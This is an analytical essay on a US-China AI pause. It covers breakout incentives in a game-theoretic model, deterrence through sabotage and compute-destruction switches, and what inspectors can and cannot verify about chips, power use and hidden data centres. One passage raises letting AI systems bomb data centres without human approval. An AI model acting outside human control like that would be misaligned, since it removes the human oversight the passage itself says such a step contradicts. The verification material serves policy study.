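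The window for answering a breakout is already shrinking, so if a government takes two months longer to act, the window becomes too short eight months sooner.

Rivals that are closer in compute also have less time. A follower that does most of its own research doesn't slow down as it nears the leader, and growing compute speeds up all of its progress instead of a small part. With no diffusion at all, the catch-up time at month d of the pause is

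T = ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ] / γ

where L is the lead in months, κ is the follower's research speed as a fraction of the leader's, and γ is 0.058, the monthly growth rate of research speed. A follower with the leader's compute that starts six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. For an agreement to be acceptable even on the first day, the leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of such a follower. It would need 7.3 months against one with half its compute and 4.9 against one with a quarter.

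If the two countries have equally good models, neither has to catch up, and any secret progress puts one ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. The agreement is acceptable until month 12.4 if gaining a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it is never acceptable if six months are enough.

The division of control matters because the country with less to gain from the agreement sets the limit. If the leader could expect 60% of control after a race, the follower would find breakout more tempting and would pay less for monitoring, and the date would move earlier, to month 2.9. Friedman made a broader version of this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the two governments may fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Gan's main example largely avoids this dispute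 by giving the two countries equal stakes.

The most interesting change is requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, because negotiators could write this into the treaty. In the main scenario, the follower's safety work adds knowledge at half the leader's rate. Gan supposes instead that the treaty requires equal rates and that inspectors check this. In his simulations, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe during and after a fully obeyed 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6.

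This small improvement adds more than six months to the agreement because it makes breakout less tempting compared with complying and gives each country more to spend on monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. Checking the safety work would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement still lasts longer than in the main example as long as the total rises by less than 27%.

Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from capability research, though. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. If so, a party could improve its models through a safety programme that the treaty requires, which would be another way to gain capability while complying. The group suggests making developers publish the code and results of their safety work, so that anyone who used it to advance capabilities would share the benefit with competitors. That might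 work well among American companies, but between the United States and China it could also increase diffusion, which shortens the time the follower needs to catch up.

### Do the model's numbers fit the United States and China?

The scenario's follower is weaker than China in its own research, which is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. That corresponds to a leader with nearly 60 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. These shares imply that China had roughly 9% of the world total. Epoch AI also found that five American companies together held 71%, about eight times as much.

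80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times China's computing power, which is closer to Gan's assumed ratio of 60 but still far below it. Under Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could do research at a quarter of the leader's speed, almost twice the speed he assumed. That is close to the case in the table where the agreement is acceptable only until month 8.

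China may use its chips less effectively, since they are often older and spread over many companies, which would bring it nearer to Gan's follower. A complete cut-off of chip exports to China would have the same effect. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

Gan's rate of compute growth, by contrast, is too high, which makes the date too early. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That means doubling every nine months, whereas Gan assumes six. The figure counts only new chips, but the total stock would grow at about the same rate if the trend continued. Refitting Gan's equation to a nine-month doubling moves the date from month 18.9 to roughly month 27. Gan also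 leaves out that growth could slow during the pause, because companies that can't train better models have less reason to buy chips.

The model also assumes that a secret programme has as much compute as the follower would have used openly. A government that had to hide its work from inspectors would probably have far less. With a tenth of the chips, its own research after two years would be about as fast as the full programme's at month 4, and catching up would take nearly 11 months instead of 5.7. Inspectors who can't find every chip could therefore still delay the catch-up considerably by keeping the hidden share small. A government that broke out openly could use all its chips, but others would notice even without inspectors.

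Other omissions make the scenario too optimistic. Gan's follower stops adopting the leader's methods while it complies and resumes only when it breaks out. A real pause might forbid training but still let the follower study the leader's models. The follower could then spend two years learning how they work and start its breakout with much of that knowledge. It could also improve its algorithms through small experiments.

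Monitoring may also become more expensive. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggested that every policy for enforcing a pause might have a breakdown point, at which the training runs that matter have become too small to catch. Gan assumes the cost of monitoring stays fixed. If that cost rose by a fifth each year, the date in his main example would move from month 18.9 to about month 13.

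### Does a breakout matter if the follower later loses?

In Gan's scenario, the leader can be overtaken and still finish first, though Gan treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the leader after a year, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace.

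The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, which it could well be. In this example the follower would have the better models for about two years, long enough to use them for cyber attacks or to improve its weapons. But a government that cared only about who first builds AI better than any human scientist would have little to fear from this breakout, so the response window would matter much less to it.

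The leader might break out too. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer, but the leader's growing compute would shorten that period as well. If a leader's breakout is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the follower has less time to answer than the leader does, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

### How much depends on the chosen payoffs?

Gan writes that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. The risks matter just as much, and they are milder in the game than in the scenario it is based on. In that scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". Gan calculates that a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance.

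If a race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster, its expected value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, while waiting is worth at least zero. A leader that discovered a breakout would therefore keep waiting. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking out. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement is then acceptable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

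A lower risk doesn't help either. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to resume racing is believable from the start, but a pause prevents less harm, so governments will pay less to protect it. At the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement is acceptable for about three days. The month 18.9 result therefore depends on governments believing that racing is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, but not so dangerous that they couldn't credibly threaten to do it.

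The benefit of pausing is also uncertain. In the simulations, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. This assumes that the first country to reach the final milestone somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the second country carries on, the chance is still 79% with the same pause.

Gan's game assumes that every inspection finding is true and public, so no government restarts a race over a false alarm. It also assumes that monitoring uses up resources but reveals no secrets, although an inspector who can confirm that a rival is complying may also learn things of military or commercial value. In the game, doubling the resources needed for monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day, so even a moderate loss of secrets could prevent one. The game covers only one review period at a time. Repeated dealings could help, because a government that expects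 to renew the agreement has more to lose by cheating.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the agreement provides less safety than it may seem to. Its monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. A 50% chance of catching a breakout in time would put a burden of 1.56 on each country on the first day of the pause, slightly more than the 1.5 it is willing to accept, and a 90% chance would raise that burden to 5.2. So the agreement works only if both governments base their decisions on the average outcome, as Gan assumes, and a leader that couldn't survive one successful breakout would need some other protection.

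## Does deterrence make a rival's gains tolerable, and would it do so for AI?

A government may be able to protect itself through deterrence, by threatening to make a rival's action fail or do the rival more harm than good. A rival facing such a threat may grow stronger without being able to use its strength, so gains permitted under the limits would matter less. Whether this works depends on why states worry about a rival's gains, which political scientists have debated since the 1980s.

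### When would a state refuse a deal that helps its rival more?

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states judge a deal partly by what the other side gets from it, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed the idea in a formula:

value of the deal = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Grieco expected k to be larger between rivals than between long-standing allies. Suppose a deal gives A 15 and B 5. B values it at 5 − k(15 − 5), or 5 − 10k, so B signs if k is below 0.5. If k is 0.8, B values the deal at −3 and turns it down, even though signing would have made it richer.

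The formula doesn't explain what makes k large or small. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that the number of states matters a great deal. If eight other states get nothing from the deal above, B falls 10 behind A but moves 5 ahead of each of them. A state that keeps refusing such deals loses ground to everyone who signs them. Fear of relative losses can block cooperation between two states, but it weakens quickly as the number of states grows. This offers little reassurance about AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

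*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Robert Powell, 1991) gives a different condition. The states in its model care only about their own payoffs, yet they may still refuse an unequal deal, because a partner that gains more could later take the rest by force. This happens only when the losses from war would be small enough to make force a real option. When the losses would be too great, the state that gains less can sign the deal and keep its gains. On this account, k depends largely on military technology, and deterrence could lower it.

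### Why can't the stronger side promise restraint?

If a state expects to gain more than its rival, its promise not to exploit that strength may be worthless, because no higher authority can enforce it and the state will later have a reason to ask for better terms. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain this difficulty, which is called the commitment problem.

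Suppose A and B share 100 units of income equally. Either could start a war, which each has an even chance of winning. The winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, to each side, so both prefer to keep their 50. They now consider a deal that would raise the total to 120, which they agree to split equally. The deal would also raise A's chance of winning a war to 70%.

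| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 50 |
| The deal as signed | 60 | 60 |
| War after the deal | 0.7 × 120 − 10 = 74 | 0.3 × 120 − 10 = 26 |
| A new split after A threatens war | at least 74 | at most 46 |

The deal offers both sides an extra 10, but B should refuse it. Once A is stronger, it can get 74 by fighting, so B would have to offer at least that much to keep the peace. B would end up with 46 or less, compared with 50 now. A may have been sincere when it promised an equal split, and growing stronger would not break any term on armaments.

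A smaller shift would give A no reason to threaten war. If A's chance of winning rose only to 58%, war would be worth slightly less than 60 to A. Powell's 2006 article therefore stresses shifts in power that are both large and rapid. Such shifts can be dangerous even without a deal. If A's chance of winning were going to rise to 70% anyway, B might prefer to fight while its chances were still even. War is worth 40 to B now but would later be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20, and A might leave B with no more than that.

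Deterrence could help in the same example. If war reduced each side's payoff by 70 instead of 10, fighting after the deal would be worth 0.7 × 120 − 70, or 14, to A. A would still have a 70% chance of winning, but it would rather keep its 60, so B could sign. Any reduction of 24 or more has this effect.

### Extra warheads and second strikes

Nuclear weapons can make war that destructive if both sides have a *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Suppose B keeps 400 warheads on submarines that A can't find. Even if A doubles its own force from 2,000 warheads to 4,000, B can still fire 400 in reply.

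B wouldn't gain much from a larger force either. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), the former Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith estimated what a retaliatory strike would do to the Soviet Union. Four hundred one-megaton warheads would destroy 76% of its industry and kill 30% of its people. Eight hundred would destroy 77% and kill 39%. Both sides had reached the point where extra warheads were nearly useless. Kissinger used similar reasoning in his reply to Schlesinger about the Soviet missiles permitted by SALT I.

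American and Soviet leaders kept competing, which they would not have done if they had fully believed this. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green showed that the United States continued to seek nuclear advantage in the 1970s. It used arms control partly to steer the competition towards advanced technology, where it was stronger. Many American officials doubted that the stalemate would last. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Green described the effort the United States put into tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the forces Moscow relied on to survive an attack. The Soviet Union kept adding thousands of warheads.

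A cautious government had some reason to keep competing, because its submarines were safe only until a rival learned how to find them. But these leaders may instead have misunderstood their own weapons or given in to domestic pressure like Senator Jackson's. The record suggests that a second-strike capability limited what either side could do with an advantage but did not make the other side indifferent to that advantage. Both governments signed agreements while the balance was shifting, and neither attacked the other.

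### Does AI have a plateau?

For AI, a plateau would be a level of capability beyond which a lead no longer lets one country threaten another's survival. Some researchers doubt that one exists. They expect developers to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think the first country to have it could gain a decisive advantage over even a nuclear-armed rival.

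Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, base this argument on the speed of research more than on any particular weapon. They use the term *intelligence recursion* for AI systems doing all the work of designing better AI systems. A country that achieved this might produce new weapons much faster than anyone else, possibly including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of ordinary progress. So a six-month lead could be tolerable before a recursion but decisive during one. If the research produced a reliable way to find submarines, it would also remove the nuclear plateau.

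Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* why a lead may not become decisive. AI has so far advanced at a manageable pace, with China about six months behind. A rival with a capable intelligence service might be able to steal the leader's trained model, which is a file that can be copied. Nuclear powers could also protect their forces well enough to survive an attack planned with superior AI.

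Factors outside the laboratory also limit what a country gains from a lead in AI. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in making batteries, drones, industrial robots and much else. A lead in models might therefore not bring dominance in everything. A design for a submarine detector is also of little use until someone builds and deploys it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that the value of AI to a country depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption. A leader that rushes could lose part of its advantage to these harms.

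In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the opposing view accepted that states would have less reason to attack each other's AI projects if the gap between them were reliably small. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether AI research will speed up sharply, and whether factories and armed forces can turn its results into power before others catch up. Nobody has observed recursive self-improvement in AI, so there is no direct evidence on either point.

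A government can worry about a rival's lead without being sure that it will be decisive. In the earlier example, if war is too costly for A to threaten by ordinary means, the deal offers B 60, compared with the 50 it has now. But if B sees a one-in-four chance that A's gain will be decisive and leave B with nothing, the deal is worth only 45. If B runs this risk only by signing, it would refuse at any chance above one in six. But A might also pull decisively ahead without a deal. If the chance is one in four either way, refusing is worth only 37.5, so B should sign.

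### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence might secretly spoil its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and bomb them only as a last resort. Knowing this, neither side would make a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime might arise by default, since states have already sabotaged weapons programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea.

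MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other after being attacked. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival succeeded, mainly to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticisms that judge MAIM by its capacity for retaliation. They compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

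They also recommend ways to make sabotage less chaotic. Governments would say in advance which activities they consider intolerable, agree on how responses would escalate, and avoid hardening their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), such a regime would slow both sides, whereas each side in a race tries to slow only its rival.

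Under MAIM, a state could still improve its chips, methods and models as long as it stayed below the level that provoked sabotage. MAIM would make those gains tolerable to rivals only if the threat of sabotage still worked when the state, now stronger, tried to use them.

### Giving each side a switch

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict, would build deterrence into the agreement. It would hold back the most dangerous software while allowing countries to build more data centres, which is how the "dry tinder" mentioned earlier would accumulate.

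Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's figures to calculate how much faster a recursion could then become. Compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make a recursion about five times as fast. A recursion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 625 (5⁴) times as fast in 2040. If it would take a year in 2030, it would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

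The project proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants the world to return roughly to its pre-deal position if the deal collapses (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

He described two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the result as software that lets either government halt the chips at any time.

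Because a hidden flaw might defeat the code, the second method puts each country's new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before they were captured. Kokotajlo considers this less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike near Washington. He isn't committed to those two host countries and would use both methods together.

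### Would the other side see the trigger?

Radar can detect a nuclear missile soon after launch, and nobody disputes what it is. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development gives no equally clear signal, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. It might also conceal data centres underground or spread training over many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises MAIM's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

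Hendrycks and Khoja name a red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The comparison is only partly convincing. When an attack takes down a power grid, the victim at least knows it has suffered serious damage. Under MAIM, a government would have to act on a prediction of harm. If the line is vague, one side may also consider a training run a permitted gain while the other considers it grounds for sabotage. Acton found the same kind of problem in the Iran memorandum.

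How long a rival has to respond is just as important. The researcher David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too short. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it would take months or years in most projections. A government that discovers a recursion after a month and needs another month to organise sabotage could stop one that takes six months but not one that takes six weeks.

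Plan A offers much better visibility. Developers would publish records of their research as it happened, so governments, rival companies and the public could look for dangerous work. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project using the remainder would progress slowly. He argues that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do so within months because they would have far more compute.

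But people with access to the records can still disagree about what they mean. In the AI Futures Project's own example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider the work dangerous, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain over whether to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this to a nuclear warning system that depends on a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that missiles may have been launched. Kokotajlo said his greatest concern was that regulators would approve something dangerous by mistake.

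The growing stock of compute would also leave less time for such arguments. If experts and leaders took three days to decide, they would use up a fifth of a 15-day recursion in 2033, while a recursion in 2040 would take less than a day. Forethought's post adds that a government breaking the deal could attack the monitoring equipment beforehand, and copy its models and methods to a safe place before anyone destroyed its data centres.

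### Would a government carry out the threat?

A state that sabotaged a nuclear power's AI project would risk war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that letting the United States reach superintelligence was safer than running that risk. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out on the necessary scale without nuclear weapons.

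Sabotage might also fail to stop the project for long. Suppose a country's compute is due to grow 2.5-fold in a year, about the pace Epoch AI found for new capacity worldwide. If a rival destroyed 90% of the existing stock but left the chip supply intact, new deliveries would replace the loss in a little over eight months. Cutting off the supply would cause a longer delay, but it would hurt China, which relies on American chips for much of its own compute.

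The RAND critics, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, found a further weakness. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows research, and that a state that insisted on doing so would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They add that today's projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings and most laboratories have lax security.

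That vulnerability may not last. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM, harden its data centres and promise massive retaliation for any attack, although they consider this risky. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

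Destroying compute would be much easier than sabotage, since the codes and the foreign sites exist for that purpose, but the other side would respond in kind. Forethought's post points out that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching its missiles, as intended, but here fear of losing its own data centres could stop a country from punishing a violation.

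A simple calculation shows when the threat would be credible. Let L be a country's loss if its rival's project ends in domination or disaster, p the chance of that outcome, and C the cost of losing its own new data centres. If destroying the compute removed the danger completely, the country would do so when

p × L > C

If L is 100 and C is 20, the country will act only if it believes the chance of the worst outcome exceeds 20%. If its economy comes to rely on AI so heavily that C rises to 50, the chance must exceed 50%. If destruction would also remove only half the danger, the threshold doubles to 100%, and the country would never act. Both sides would be complying as they built up their AI economies, so the deterrent would gradually weaken without any violation.

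Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying data centres would be huge and would grow, but he sees this as a strength because he doesn't want governments to destroy them over a tariff dispute. If one country went ahead and built superintelligence while the others were too unsure of the danger to stop it, he thinks the risk would probably be lower than it is today, because countries would have had years to study the technology. This answer assumes that governments' fear roughly matches the real danger. If a new president dismissed the risk, or the public grew used to AI, the threat could remain formally in place with nobody intending to carry it out.

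Destroying the data centres might not be enough either. By the 2030s, Plan A expects AI-run factories and large numbers of robots, which could quickly replace the lost chips. Forethought's post concludes that each side would have to destroy most of the other's physical economy, and it doubts that any government would do so. One remedy it raises is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could start a war. It would also contradict the understanding on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

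### Who would gain from carrying it out?

A threat meant as a last resort is less reassuring if one side would gain from using it. Under MAIM, the follower has the stronger incentive, because sabotage narrows the gap whether or not the leader's project is dangerous. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counted stealing a model as a form of sabotage, since it also reduces the leader's advantage. The leader might well retaliate against the follower's smaller projects, but it would have more to lose if both sides sabotaged each other.

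Whether deterrence would make a rival's gains tolerable under Plan A depends on the measure used. Countries would store some compute beyond their rivals' reach, in proportion to what they held before the deal. Forethought's post gives the resulting shares.

| World compute | United States | China | Other countries | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2040, with the deal intact | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |
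| After mutual destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

China would gain ground in compute while the deal lasted but lose it if either side used the switch. It therefore has a reason not to punish an American breakout, even one it fears. But it would keep its gains in algorithms, because Plan A requires developers to publish their methods. Forethought's post describes this as a serious drawback for the United States, since China could begin a new race with up-to-date methods and a stronger industrial base.

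According to a comment under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, China might instead be tempted to trigger the destruction on purpose if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, because it would come out stronger. Suppose both economies produce 100 units, and losing the data centres would reduce American output by 50 and Chinese output by 30. China would then produce 70 units to America's 50, although it would have only a tenth of America's compute. A government might accept this if it expected a long conventional war, but would not if it expected a new AI race.

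An American president who foresaw this might refuse to sign, and China might refuse because it feared an erratic president with a switch. Increasing everyone's losses from destruction wouldn't remove the imbalance. The critic also asked what procedure would settle disputes before anyone used the switch, and a Plan A author replied that they had deliberately left governments to handle disputes case by case.

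Other countries would complicate the bargain. Mongolia and Canada could threaten the data centres on their own soil, and Kokotajlo calls building there a huge concession to the hosts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that investments in overseas data centres can become dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. If Europe reached the AI frontier and put some of its data centres within range of the United States and others within range of China, neither power could stop a European breakout without trusting its main rival to help.

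The deal proposed in Forethought's post would avoid much of this by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting capability grow slowly through better algorithms. If it collapsed, the parties would need time to build the hardware for a fast recursion, so a switch would be less necessary. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but preferred his own plan. He argued that governments can't undo algorithmic progress the way they can destroy a data centre, and that new methods could break existing safety techniques, whereas extra chips would let developers use safer but less efficient systems. The deal would also make better algorithms, probably the hardest permitted gain to observe, the main way for either side to pull ahead.

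## What can AI verification show, and what does it give away?

Neither a deterrent nor a limit is of much use to a government that can't see what its rival is doing. Arms-control inspectors have usually dealt with this by counting things. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every departing truck for missiles banned by the INF Treaty, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Neutron detectors could distinguish one type of missile from another, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

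Nuclear inspectors can also test a uranium sample to see how enriched it is, and reactor fuel differs measurably from bomb material. By contrast, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical traces. An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't tell by examining them whether they trained a medical model or a cyberweapon.

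| Object | What inspectors can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Their number, from satellites | Warheads per missile, accuracy |
| Warheads | Their number, if the owner grants access | Warheads stored elsewhere |
| Enriched uranium | Quantity and enrichment level | Undeclared plants |
| AI chips | Number and type at declared sites | What the chips computed |
| Data centres | Location and power use | Purpose, and small or hidden sites |
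| Training runs | Operations used, if the records are honest | Capability gained per operation |
| Research | Code and records at declared laboratories | Ideas and small experiments |

Chips in large data centres are about as easy to count as missile silos. But a rival worries mostly about the items in the last two rows of the table, where inspectors have much less to count.

### How would inspectors check a declared training run?

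Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a company declares a data centre with a hundred thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. In 30 days these chips can do about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. Inspectors would try to account for all of that capacity. If they could show that permitted work and idle time made up more than 99% of it, too little would be left for a forbidden run that month, though a violator could still spread a run over several months.

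Inspectors would start by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. This fails if the company or its government keeps other chips elsewhere. Chips could also help prove their own location. A server sends a chip a coded message, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

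A meter on the power supply would then show how much energy the chips use. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies with conditions that the operator controls and the meter doesn't measure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia's A100 chip. They calculated that a meter and a check on the declared type of arithmetic couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

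That bound assumes the worst about every unknown at once, but in a real test they still hid work equal to 41% of capacity. Applying all the further restrictions they considered together lowered the bound to 5.9%. Some of those restrictions are assumptions about what a cheater would do, and one requires a way of observing the chips' clock speed that nobody can deploy yet.

Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the cap. In the example, 5.9% comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations a month, six times the size of the largest permitted run. Under a cap of 10²⁶, the operator would need about 16 months to complete a forbidden run in secret.

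*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on the different question of whether a power meter can reveal training on chips that are supposedly only running finished models. The method caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The result covers training in which the chips work in step. Power data may therefore be better for identifying the kind of work chips do than for measuring the amount.

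Finally, inspectors would check the company's records. During training, the company would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. Inspectors would re-run a few of these stretches and see whether they got the same result. They would need a computer cluster that both governments trusted, which someone would still have to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists a second unsolved problem, which is how to spot code and data designed to pass such a partial check. Even a perfect re-run confirms only that the declared work took place, so inspectors would need other evidence to rule out undeclared work on the same chips.

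### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but for now they expect a determined state could get around the three technical ones. The next table is based mainly on their paper and Ansari's ratings.

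| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Depends on whether staff will talk |
| Power metering | Usable now to find large loads | Measures hidden work poorly |
| Chip registry and software location checks | Near term | Smuggled chips and stolen keys |
| Network taps | Proposal | Needs devices that both sides trust |
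| Re-running declared work | Needs research | Needs a trusted cluster |
| Counting operations inside chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Chips that need several governments' approval for large runs | Speculative | No prototype or agreed procedure |

Work on the proposals continues. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checks.

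Ansari found that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. By one estimate he cites, a method for counting operations inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That is five and a half to eight years in total, so a five-year pause like the one in Plan A could end before inspectors could rely on this method.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments needn't wait for missing technology, because physical access can often substitute for it. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre and question its staff don't need a chip that reports on itself, but they would also see much more than the chip would report.

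### How much compute could a government hide?

These checks apply to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how well inspectors could find the rest. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and one with 100 H100s could fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones.

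The 10,000-chip threshold assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is, inspectors can't rule out a secret site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also used ownership records to set a rough upper limit on hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

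At the speed in the example above, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, and 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ in a month. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so a hidden site could exceed most of them.

But even 100,000 chips would be a small part of a large country's stock. The smuggling estimates given earlier imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the hidden site would hold about 5%. In Gan's scenario, two years into a pause, the follower's catch-up time was nearly twice as long when its secret programme was limited to a tenth of its chips. Inspectors may therefore be able to prevent a fast breakout even if they can't stop every forbidden run.

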